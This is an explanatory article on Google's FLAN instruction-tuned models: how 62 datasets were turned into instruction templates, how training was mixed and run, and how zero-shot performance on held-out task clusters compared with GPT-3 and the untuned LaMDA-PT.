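# Google's FLAN models: instruction tuning from FLAN (2021) to Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM (2022)

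## Language models and fine-tuning before FLAN

FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net, is a language model that Google researchers introduced in September 2021. They made it by instruction tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language and paired with a target answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 62 existing datasets. A year later, Google tuned two other models, T5 and PaLM, on a much larger collection of about 1,800 tasks and called the results Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. Unlike OpenAI's InstructGPT models of early 2022, the Flan models were not trained on people's judgments of a model's answers. They therefore give some evidence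 of how close a model can come to being a usable assistant by learning only from tasks with known answers.

### What a pretrained model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

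$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. The text needs no labels, so the amount of it can be enormous. Google pretrained LaMDA-PT, the model later fine-tuned into FLAN, on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of it English. T5 was pretrained on much the same principle, but it learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token.

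A large pretrained language model learns a good deal of grammar and general knowledge because it needs both to predict the next token well, but it will not necessarily do what someone asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

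### Fine-tuning for one task, and prompting

Until about 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model for a single task. They collected labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and continued training until the model reliably produced the right label. This gave strong benchmark scores, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Such a dataset is hard to collect for many tasks, such as critiquing a short story. A large model can also pick up accidental regularities in a narrow dataset and then do worse on anything else. Fine-tuning also requires storing a separate copy of the weights for every task, as Bosma and Wei (2021) note in *Introducing FLAN*, Google's blog post on the model.

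Brown and colleagues tested an alternative with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They left the parameters unchanged and described the task in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples. In their illustration, reproduced in *The Prompt Report* (2024), it consists of the line "Translate English to French:" followed by "cheese =>" for the model to complete. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples, such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", between those two lines. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples.

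The examples helped a little on some tests and a lot on others. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether one statement follows from another, it scored 46.4% with no examples and 82.1% with 32, according to the figures that Wei and colleagues reprint. Random guessing would get 33.3%. CommitmentBank has only 56 questions, so GPT-3 went from 26 right answers to 46, which is still a big difference.

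Language models often needed examples of a task even when one sentence could describe it, partly because a description can leave the expected format unclear. Brown and colleagues call some zero-shot requests "unfairly hard" and give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, where even a person would not know which columns to include. Wei and colleagues suggest another reason, that a prompt without examples often looks unlike anything in the pretraining data. People worked around this by writing the task as text that the model would naturally complete. Bosma and Wei describe a prompt that classifies a film review without asking for a classification. It reads "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is", and the model adds "positive" or "negative". This works for some tasks, but it is an unnatural way to give a computer instructions.

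### What the base model did with an instruction

Wei and colleagues show what happened when a task wasn't phrased as text for the model to continue. They gave LaMDA-PT the input "'The dog runs.' Translate this sentence to French." Instead of translating the sentence, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

This is a plausible next sentence, which is what pretraining teaches a model to produce. The model could also translate into French when the prompt included examples. With a GPT-3-style prompt and five solved examples, LaMDA-PT scored 31.5 BLEU on a standard English-to-French test, close to GPT-3's 32.6 with 64 examples. (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.) Without the examples, the score fell to 11.2, so a plain request was a poor way to get a translation. With FLAN's instructions as prompts, the untuned model scored near zero on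 most tasks that call for free text, so Wei and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts for the baseline instead.

LaMDA-PT lacked zero-shot steerability, a useful term for how reliably an instruction alone, with no examples, gets a model to do the task described. A model can know how to do a task and still lack this steerability.

### Three prompts for one question

The FLAN paper also shows one question in the styles of T5, GPT-3 and FLAN. The question tests natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. Sentence A is "At my age you will probably have learnt one lesson." Sentence B is "It's not certain how many lessons you'll learn by your thirties."

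| Style | Prompt |
|---|---|
| T5 | cb hypothesis: A premise: B |
| GPT-3 | A question: B true, false, or neither? answer: |
| FLAN | Premise: A Hypothesis: B Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

The "cb" in the first prompt is short for CommitmentBank, the dataset's name. This tag is meaningless to a model that was not trained on it, which is why Wei and colleagues say that T5's style would fail in the zero-shot setting. Some T5 prefixes are clearer, such as "translate English to German:", which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues used in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5. That prefix reads like an instruction, but in training it was a fixed string attached to one task.

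The GPT-3 prompt resembles a school worksheet. It breaks off after "answer:", where the likeliest continuation is an answer. Only the FLAN prompt is something one might put to a person. (The T5 and FLAN versions disagree about which sentence is the premise. This looks like a slip in the paper, and it does not affect the comparison of styles.)

### Two kinds of further training

To make a model respond to the third kind of prompt, Google used supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs an instruction $x$, including any text it applies to, with a target answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the log-probability of the target given the instruction, added up over all the examples:

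$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In the dog example, $x$ might be "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and $y$ would be "Le chien court." Training is again next-token prediction, but the loss counts only the tokens in the answer. At each step the model sees the correct beginning of the answer, even if it would have written something else. The targets can come from an existing dataset, as they did for FLAN, or from people who write example answers, called demonstrations. In both cases training raises the probability of the one recorded answer and gives no credit for an equally good translation in other words.

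Preference learning instead starts from people's comparisons between answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a language model write four continuations of a text and asked people to pick the best one, because people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to give higher numbers to the answers people chose than to the ones they passed over. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model drifts too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first did supervised fine-tuning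 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. RLHF is useful for tasks such as story writing, where people can compare two answers even though no dataset contains the correct one. The risk is that the model learns whatever the judges happen to reward. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the researchers suspected that some judges were using copying as a quick check for accuracy.

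### Earlier attempts at one model for many tasks

FLAN had several precursors that used supervised training. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) recast ten tasks as questions about a passage, so that translation became "What is the translation from English to German?", and trained one network on all ten. The network did not include a pretrained language model, but it scored 62% on an inference dataset that was not in its training data. It could also handle new label words, such as "happy" and "angry" in place of "positive" and "negative". These were new texts and new wordings for kinds of task it had been trained on, which is a much easier test than a new kind of task.

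Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) limited *UnifiedQA* to question answering but started from a pretrained T5 with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on eight datasets in four formats, from multiple choice to free answers, and dropped T5's tags, so the model had to infer the format from the question. It matched eight separate models, each trained on a single dataset, and did well on 12 datasets it was not trained on.

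The step from new datasets to new tasks came in the spring of 2021 with *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced Natural Instructions, a dataset of 61 tasks built from the guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers. The instructions are long, with definitions, things to avoid, and good and bad examples. The team fine-tuned BART, a small pretrained model, on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. The version trained with instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks than the version without, and only the version with instructions kept improving as the number of training tasks grew. This was not fully a zero-shot result on new kinds of task, because the instructions usually included solved examples and, in one of the main set-ups, the test tasks came from the same six categories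 as the training tasks. The researchers also tried leaving out a whole category.

CrossFit, by Qinyuan Ye, Bill Yuchen Lin and Xiang Ren, dates from the same month. Longpre, Hou and colleagues count 159 tasks in it in *The Flan Collection* (2023). It aimed to train BART on many tasks so that the model could learn a new one from a few examples, with less emphasis on instructions. Meta-tuning, by Ruiqi Zhong and three co-authors, was closer to Google's later approach. According to Wei and colleagues, Zhong's team fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 43 classification tasks phrased as yes/no questions and tested it zero-shot on unseen tasks.

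Bosma and Wei acknowledge that FLAN was not the first model trained on instructions, but they claim that its scale was new. FLAN was about a thousand times the size of the BART model used in the Natural Instructions and CrossFit experiments, and its tasks ranged well beyond yes/no questions.

### From FLAN to the Flan Collection

The main releases followed over the next sixteen months:

- September 2021: Wei and colleagues publish the FLAN paper. Google releases the code for building the training data, but not the model.
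- October 2021: Victor Sanh and colleagues publish T0, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that they fine-tuned in much the same way and made public.
- March 2022: Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT paper, which combines demonstrations with RLHF.
- October 2022: Google presents Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, the latter with up to 540 billion parameters. Their training data, known as Flan 2022, holds 1,836 tasks, though papers differ on what counts as one task. Some of the examples include a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the final answer.
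- January 2023: Longpre and colleagues publish the Flan Collection paper. They release the 2022 data and methods, and they remove parts of the recipe one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

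## How FLAN turned 62 datasets into instructions

Wei and colleagues made FLAN's training data almost entirely from material that already existed, and the fine-tuning itself took only a few days.

### The base model

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only transformer with 137 billion parameters. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. In the decoder-only kind, a single network processes text from left to right and predicts the next token, whereas T5 has a separate part for processing the input. LaMDA-PT is the pretrained version of LaMDA, Google's conversation model, before Google fine-tuned it for dialogue.

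Even so, about half of the model's pretraining data came from dialogues on public forums, according to *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study that tested a smaller LaMDA model. Filtered web pages, code and English Wikipedia made up 12.5% each, and a smaller share was text in other languages. This dialogue evidently didn't teach the model to carry out a request, since it failed to translate "The dog runs".

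*LaMDA* (2022), by Thoppilan and colleagues, describes a pretraining corpus of 1.56 trillion words and a training run of about 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 chips. That paper puts the corpus at 2.81 trillion tokens. The FLAN paper at first gave the same number and later corrected it to 2.49 trillion. In an early version of the FLAN paper, Wei and colleagues called this data less clean than GPT-3's and expected the untuned model to do slightly worse than GPT-3 on standard language tests.

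### Sixty-two datasets in twelve clusters

Writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have taken a lot of resources, so the team collected 62 public datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, an online library of machine learning data. They grouped the datasets by type of task into twelve "task clusters".

| Task cluster | Datasets | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 11 | Write a shorter version of a text |
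| Translation | 8 | Translate between English and another language |
| Natural language inference | 7 | Decide whether one sentence follows from another |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | Various tasks, such as fixing punctuation |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | Answer a question about a passage |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | Pick, for example, the likelier cause of an event |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative |
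| Paraphrase detection | 4 | Decide whether two sentences mean the same thing |
| Structured data to text | 4 | Put structured facts into ordinary sentences |
| Closed-book question answering | 3 | Answer a factual question without a passage |
| Coreference resolution | 3 | Work out which person or thing a word refers to |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 2 | Answer questions that need a passage and everyday knowledge |

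The clusters matter mainly for testing, because the team left a whole cluster out of training at a time to see how the model performed on a new type of task. The boundaries between clusters are partly a matter of judgment. Wei and colleagues point out, for example, that sentiment analysis could count as a small part of reading comprehension.

Using existing datasets also meant that the model practised tasks researchers already used as benchmarks, many of which have short answers that are easy to mark. The three clusters that mostly call for longer writing (summarisation, translation and structured data to text) contain 23 of the 62 datasets. Google's 2022 collection, which Longpre and colleagues later released, is much larger, but it also relies heavily on existing datasets.

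### From a dataset example to an instruction

A template is a sentence pattern with gaps for the parts of an example. The team wrote ten by hand for each dataset, rather than for each cluster, because similar datasets still need slightly different wording. For example, one may contain film reviews and another Yelp reviews. The 62 datasets have fewer than 620 distinct templates because all the translation datasets share a set.

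One of the paper's examples comes from natural language inference. The premise is about the Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov, who set a record by staying in space for 438 days. The hypothesis is "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space." The dataset also has a label for the pair, which is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise. With the premise shortened a little, one template gives this input:

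```
Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov once spent 438 days in space, a record.

Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that
Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space?

OPTIONS:
- yes
- no
```

Another template gives this one:

```
Read the following and determine if the hypothesis
can be inferred from the premise:

Premise: Russian cosmonaut Valery Polyakov once spent 438 days in space, a record.
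Hypothesis: Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space.

OPTIONS:
- yes
- no
```

The target is "yes" in both cases. The technical label "entailment" no longer appears, so a person could answer the question without knowing anything about the dataset. Each time an example comes up in training, the program picks one of the dataset's templates at random.

For each dataset, up to three of the ten templates reverse the task. Most templates for a film-review dataset show the review and ask whether it is positive or negative. A reversed template asks the model to write a negative review, for example, and uses the review from the dataset as the target. This way, data collected for classification also gives the model some practice at writing.

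Filling in templates automatically can produce odd English. One input made from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, reads, "Can we conclude that can i get canadian citizenship if my grandfather was canadian?" The templates also preserve mistakes in the original data. The paper's example of English-to-German translation pairs an English sentence about the town of Nordenham with a German sentence about a 30-metre drop in the land at Loyermoor. Such a pair can't teach a model anything useful about translation, though a few among thousands of good ones probably do little harm.

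The team wrote ten templates to keep the model from relying too heavily on one wording, but in its later tests the number of templates made almost no difference.

### Why the prompts list the possible answers

Both cosmonaut inputs end with the word OPTIONS and a list of possible answers. Wei and colleagues added this suffix to classification tasks, where the answer must be one of a fixed set. Tasks such as translation don't need it, because the model can answer with any text.

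The suffix deals with a problem in the method that Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3, called rank classification. Instead of letting the model write freely, researchers calculate the probability it gives to each permitted answer and take the highest. If $x$ is the prompt and $C$ is the set of permitted answers, the prediction is:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\;p_\theta(c\mid x)$$

The trouble is that a language model gives probabilities to particular strings of words, and there are many ways to say yes. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the possible replies to a question (the numbers are invented):

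- "yes": 25%
- "it does": 20%
- "correct": 15%
- "no": 40%

The three replies that mean yes add up to 60%, but rank classification compares only "yes" at 25% with "no" at 40%, so it picks "no".

The suffix lists the permitted answers in the prompt, and the training target is always one of them. The model can therefore learn to put nearly all its probability on the listed answers, which leaves little for "it does" or "correct". Learning a single pair of labels isn't enough, because some inference datasets have a third option, "It's impossible to say", and the order of the options varies among the examples printed in the paper.

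The list of options lowered scores on five datasets that amount to finishing a sentence or passage, including HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a paragraph. For these, Wei and colleagues went back to ranking the answers without a list. One likely reason for the lower scores is that LaMDA-PT was already good at judging how well an ending continues a text, and a list of options separates the text from its ending.

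### Mixing large and small datasets

The datasets vary widely in size. Some of the translation sets have more than ten million training examples, while CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, has 250. The team used 200 of these for training and kept 50 for comparing templates. If the program had drawn examples at random from all the datasets combined, the model would have trained almost entirely on translation.

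The team used two limits to prevent this. First, they kept at most 30,000 training examples from any dataset. Then they used a scheme from the T5 paper called examples-proportional mixing, in which a larger dataset comes up more often, but only up to a maximum size, here 3,000. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples after the first limit, the probability that the next example comes from it is:

$$w_i=\frac{\min(n_i,\,3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\,3000)}$$

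CommitmentBank counts as 200 examples and a dataset with 30,000 examples counts as 3,000, so the model is trained on them in a ratio of 1:15. Without the 3,000 limit, the ratio would be 1:150.

The table shows how this works for four of the datasets. RTE is another inference dataset, and Natural Questions contains questions answerable from Wikipedia. The last column gives the chance of drawing one particular example, relative to the chance of drawing one from CommitmentBank.

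| Dataset | Training examples kept | Size for mixing | Relative chance per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| RTE | 2,290 | 2,290 | 1 |
| BoolQ | 9,227 | 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Natural Questions | 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.10 |

BoolQ is sampled as often as Natural Questions, or as a translation dataset that originally had ten million sentence pairs. Each dataset's size counts as at most 3,000, so the 62 sizes add up to at most 186,000, and any dataset with at least 3,000 examples supplies at least 1.6% of the training examples.

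However, the scheme does not balance the clusters. A cluster's share depends mostly on how many datasets it contains, so the model trained on far more examples of summarisation, which had eleven datasets, than of closed-book question answering, which had three. The difference was probably even larger in tokens, because news articles are much longer than trivia questions.

### The training run

The team fine-tuned the model for 30,000 steps, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch of 8,192 tokens. They computed the adjustments with an algorithm called Adafactor. It needs less memory than the more common Adam, which helps with a model this large. The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, was $3\times10^{-5}$.

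An input could have up to 1,024 tokens and a target up to 256. A batch had room for only about six examples of the maximum length, but many were much shorter. To avoid wasting space on padding, the team packed several short examples into one sequence, with a special marker between each input and its target. Summarisation was their largest cluster, but Wei and colleagues concede that 1,024 tokens is too short for most summarisation tasks.

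The whole run took about 60 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores. For their tests, the team always used the model from the last step and did not go looking for an earlier version that happened to score better. The number of tokens it processed is easy to work out:

$$30{,}000\times 8{,}192 = 245{,}760{,}000$$

That is about 246 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus. The loss counts only the answers, so the model was trained to predict just a fraction of the 246 million. In the cosmonaut example, the input is a whole paragraph, but only the word "yes" counts toward the loss.

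The 0.01% figure compares fine-tuning with the whole corpus, but the model may not have processed all of it in pretraining. The number and size of the training steps give an estimate that doesn't depend on how much it processed. Wei and colleagues put fine-tuning at less than 2% of the number of pretraining steps, and each pretraining step used 256,000 tokens according to *LaMDA*, about 31 times as many as a fine-tuning step. On these figures, fine-tuning used less than 0.07% as many tokens as pretraining.

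Fine-tuning FLAN used 64 TPUv3 chips (128 cores) for 60 hours, or 3,840 chip-hours. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 1.4 million chip-hours used for pretraining.

The token count also gives a rough idea of how often each example was used. If the average example was 200 tokens long, which is only a guess, the run's 246 million tokens included about 1.2 million examples. Each of CommitmentBank's 200 examples would have been used at least six times, usually with a different template, while many of the 30,000 from Natural Questions would never have been used. This isn't much material for learning new facts or a new language, so FLAN must have got most of its knowledge from pretraining. Instruction tuning could plausibly have taught it how to use that knowledge to follow instructions.

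## How FLAN performed on task types it had not seen

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on each type of task using a version trained without that type, to see whether it could do the task from the instruction alone.

### Leaving out a whole cluster

A dataset counts as unseen in these tests only if the training data included nothing from its cluster. For the inference tests, the team fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and so on, and left out all seven inference datasets. They also removed the four paraphrase datasets, because two sentences that mean the same thing also follow from each other, which left 51 datasets for training. When they tested reading comprehension with commonsense, they removed that cluster as well as the separate reading comprehension and commonsense clusters.

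Holding out a whole task type is stricter than holding out one dataset at a time. UnifiedQA was tested on new datasets, but they were all question answering, which it had trained on, and Bosma and Wei point out that training on one such dataset might help with another. The problem is worse for natural language inference, where most datasets have a premise, a hypothesis and the same two or three labels, so for a model trained on six of them, only the sentences in the seventh would be new.

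The design also means that "FLAN" refers to ten models in the results, one for each task cluster tested. The model for the inference tests was trained on translation, for example, so the translation tests required a different one. At 60 hours per model, training all ten would take about 600 hours. The team did not test the miscellaneous and summarisation clusters. Anyone who wanted to use FLAN would prefer a version trained on every cluster, so the held-out scores mainly show how well the method works.

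### The comparison with GPT-3

Wei and colleagues could compare FLAN with GPT-3 on 25 datasets, counting each direction of translation separately. With no solved examples for either model, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of them, although GPT-3 is somewhat larger. It tied on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and lost on the other four. (The first version of the paper gave 19 wins, because the team had used a different set of TriviaQA questions from GPT-3's.)

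FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 datasets when the team used, for each dataset, the template that scored best on development data, usually 200 labelled examples that they had set aside. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021), which introduced T0, argues that a test is not truly zero-shot if researchers pick the prompt this way, because they have used labelled examples of the task. That seems right in principle, but it hardly changes the count. When FLAN's scores are averaged over all templates instead, it beats GPT-3 on 19.

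The wording of the template matters a lot on some datasets. On CommitmentBank, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, while the template chosen on development data scored 83.9%, or 47 of the 56 questions. Choosing a template this way doesn't always help. On the first round of ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool language models, the chosen template scored 46.4%, slightly below the average of 47.7%.

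FLAN without examples even beat GPT-3 with examples on 10 datasets, according to Wei and colleagues. Their final table shows the same count using FLAN's average score, and 12 using the best template.

The table below shows averages for nine of the ten clusters, calculated from Wei and colleagues' results for each dataset, with the number of tests in brackets. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates, and LaMDA-PT is the same model before tuning. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but translation is scored in BLEU and structured data to text in ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text.

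| Task cluster | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (5) | 47.0 | 44.5 | 56.2 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 60.9 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 72.6 |
| Closed-book question answering (4) | 35.9 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 55.7 |
| Translation (6) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
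| Commonsense reasoning (4) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Coreference resolution (2) | 74.7 | 65.0 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 83.1 |
| Sentiment analysis (4) | 63.5 | 82.1 | 88.6 | – | – |
| Paraphrase detection (3) | 44.7 | 58.8 | 67.6 | – | – |
| Structured data to text (4) | 8.8 | 59.4 | 48.9 | – | – |

The averages hide big differences between datasets. One of the largest gains was on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. LaMDA-PT scored 41.8% and FLAN 77.4%, while GPT-3 scored 65.4% even with 100 solved examples. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN 80.2%, so tuning made no real difference. The tenth cluster, reading comprehension with commonsense, has only two datasets. Scores rose from 34.1% to 58.4% on CosmosQA but fell from 87.8% to 67.8% on ReCoRD.

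The few-shot scores of LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, help explain FLAN's gains. In translation, LaMDA-PT scored 10.0 BLEU without examples and 31.7 with a handful of solved ones, while FLAN scored 31.0 without any. On TriviaQA, LaMDA-PT scored 21.9% without examples and 63.3% with them, and FLAN scored 66.5% without any. On tasks like these, instruction tuning mostly got the model to do on request what it could already do with examples.

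On inference and reading comprehension, by contrast, solved examples did little for LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, and FLAN did clearly better than LaMDA-PT with or without them. Tuning on other tasks may have taught FLAN something useful about these ones, or solved examples may have been a poor way to bring out what LaMDA-PT already knew. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

Later work on when the improvement happens fits the idea that the model had much of the ability before instruction tuning. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) measured a model's loss on the correct answers to unseen tasks at many points during instruction tuning. For most tasks, the loss dropped sharply early on and then levelled off or fell slowly. Some of that early drop may only mean that the model had learned what an answer should look like, for example that it should be short.

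On some datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 but still did poorly. On the first round of ANLI, where random guessing would get 33.3%, GPT-3 got 34.6% without examples and FLAN got 47.7%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that models fine-tuned for a single dataset still do better on most of the datasets. On RTE, for instance, a fine-tuned T5 scores 92.5% and FLAN 78.3%. The gains also depended on the model's size, since the same tuning made much smaller models worse at unseen tasks.

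T0 provides some independent support for the method. Though much smaller than FLAN, it matched or beat GPT-3 without examples on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, according to Webson and colleagues. The two exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, where FLAN also had trouble.

### Tasks that amount to finishing a text

HellaSwag and Winogrande belong to a group of seven commonsense and coreference datasets that researchers can phrase as text for the model to complete. FLAN's average score was higher than LaMDA-PT's on only three of them:

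| Dataset | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | Change | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 | 83.2 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 | 91.0 |
| PIQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 | 81.0 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 | 88.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 | 70.2 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 | 90.2 |

All scores are zero-shot. The count of three overstates FLAN's gains, because COPA has 100 test questions and a gain of 0.6 points is less than one question. With the best template, FLAN also scores higher on Winogrande.

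Wei and colleagues argue that an instruction is largely redundant when the task closely resembles pretraining. One WSC273 item reads "Jane knocked on Susan's door, but there was no answer." The model has to choose between "Jane was out." and "Susan was out." A model that is good at predicting what comes next can pick the second without being told what the task is.

This accounts well for the scores that barely moved, but not for StoryCloze or ReCoRD. StoryCloze is also a completion task, in which the model ends a short story, yet FLAN gained almost 13 points on it. On ReCoRD, where the model completes a news article, FLAN lost 20 points, and a redundant instruction shouldn't lower the score that much. On HellaSwag, FLAN was 22 points behind GPT-3, but so was its base model, LaMDA-PT, so the gap has more to do with the base model than with instruction tuning.

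Webson and colleagues tested the explanation on T0 by removing the instructions from two of these datasets. On HellaSwag, the median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's, so the instructions had lowered T0's score rather than just being redundant. On Winogrande, removing them made no substantial difference.

### Was the untuned model at a disadvantage?

LaMDA-PT was tested with GPT-3's prompts, unadjusted. It also had room for at most ten solved examples, while GPT-3 often had 32 or more. LaMDA-PT might well have done better with its own prompts, so the tables probably overstate the benefit of instruction tuning somewhat.

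A model's score can depend on the prompt. Webson and colleagues tried ten prompts for RTE on what they believed to be the same GPT-3 model. It scored 58.8% with the prompt from the GPT-3 paper and a median of 53.0% with the other nine, when guessing would get 50%. FLAN averaged 78.3% on RTE over its own ten templates. Instruction tuning may therefore help someone who simply types a request more than the tables suggest, even if the gain over a carefully prompted model is smaller.

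Wei and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words, using a method called prompt tuning. The prompt here is a short sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers of the kind the model uses internally to represent tokens. If $P$ stands for these vectors, training finds the values that make the correct answers most likely while the model's own parameters $\theta$ stay fixed:

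$$\max_{P}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta(y\mid P,x)$$

The team fitted ten vectors separately for LaMDA-PT and FLAN on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They kept the same rule about leaving out clusters. To keep the comparison fair to the untuned model, they chose some of the settings because they had worked well for LaMDA-PT in early trials.

FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT on all eight tasks. With only 32 training examples per task, FLAN averaged 78.1 and LaMDA-PT 63.8. With the full training sets, they averaged 87.4 and 79.2, so FLAN with 32 examples per task nearly matched LaMDA-PT with the full sets. These results are probably the best evidence that FLAN's advantage wasn't due only to prompts that didn't suit LaMDA-PT.

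The experiment also helps explain FLAN's 20-point drop on ReCoRD. With a fitted prompt and the full training set, FLAN scored 85.1% and LaMDA-PT 84.8%, so FLAN had evidently not lost the ability to complete news articles. The drop probably came from how it responded to the written prompts.

Finally, the team tuned a version of FLAN on prompts that included solved examples as well as instructions, and tested it with up to 16 examples. It scored higher than zero-shot FLAN on most datasets. Its score on structured data to text rose from 48.9 to 60.5, just above the untuned model's few-shot score. On CommitmentBank, its score rose from 64.1% to 82.6%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. A few solved examples can apparently make up for a badly worded instruction. However, the score on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

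### How separate were the clusters?

Leaving out a cluster only works as a test if the remaining clusters are different from it. OpenbookQA is in the reading comprehension cluster because each question comes with a fact, such as "soil is a renewable resource for growing plants". The model then has to choose whether a growing plant can find an endless resource in dirt, pesticides, pay or beans. ARC is in the closed-book cluster and consists of school science questions with four options, such as which season the Northern Hemisphere has when it tilts towards the Sun. When Wei and colleagues left out reading comprehension, ARC stayed in the training data, so some of the 36-point gain on OpenbookQA may come from practice on a very similar task.

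The inference tests have a related problem. BoolQ, which stayed in training for those tests, shares the wording "can we conclude that" with one of the inference templates and also has yes-or-no answers. The T0 team was more cautious in one respect, keeping sentence-completion datasets out of T0's training partly because they might be too similar to inference. FLAN trained on two such datasets, HellaSwag and StoryCloze, before its inference tests.

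Training on a similar task doesn't guarantee a gain, however. WNLI, one of the inference datasets, uses the same kind of puzzle as WSC273, yet FLAN did no better than LaMDA-PT on WSC273. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted way exists to measure how similar two tasks are. Webson and colleagues also call the categories fuzzy, and sorted their own datasets by format instead of skill.

The tests also didn't measure how well FLAN followed instructions written in someone else's style, because the same team wrote the templates for training and testing. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which introduced a benchmark of more than 1,600 tasks, tested several instruction-tuned models on longer task definitions with two solved examples. Most did better than their untuned versions on unseen tasks, but T0 was only slightly ahead of its own. The paper suggests that this may be because T0's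 training prompts were in a very different style. FLAN's held-out scores can't rule out the same problem.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus is so large that it could easily contain some of the test questions. Wei and colleagues checked for this using the procedure Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3. They flagged every test example that shared a run of words (usually about 13) with the corpus, then compared FLAN's score on the whole test with its score on the remaining "clean" examples. If FLAN had been relying on memorised answers, the clean score should be lower.

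For most datasets the two scores were almost the same. FLAN scored 74.6% on all of OpenbookQA and 74.8% on the clean part. On RTE, where the team had flagged about a third of the questions, the scores were 84.1% and 84.2%. The translation scores differed by no more than 0.3 BLEU.

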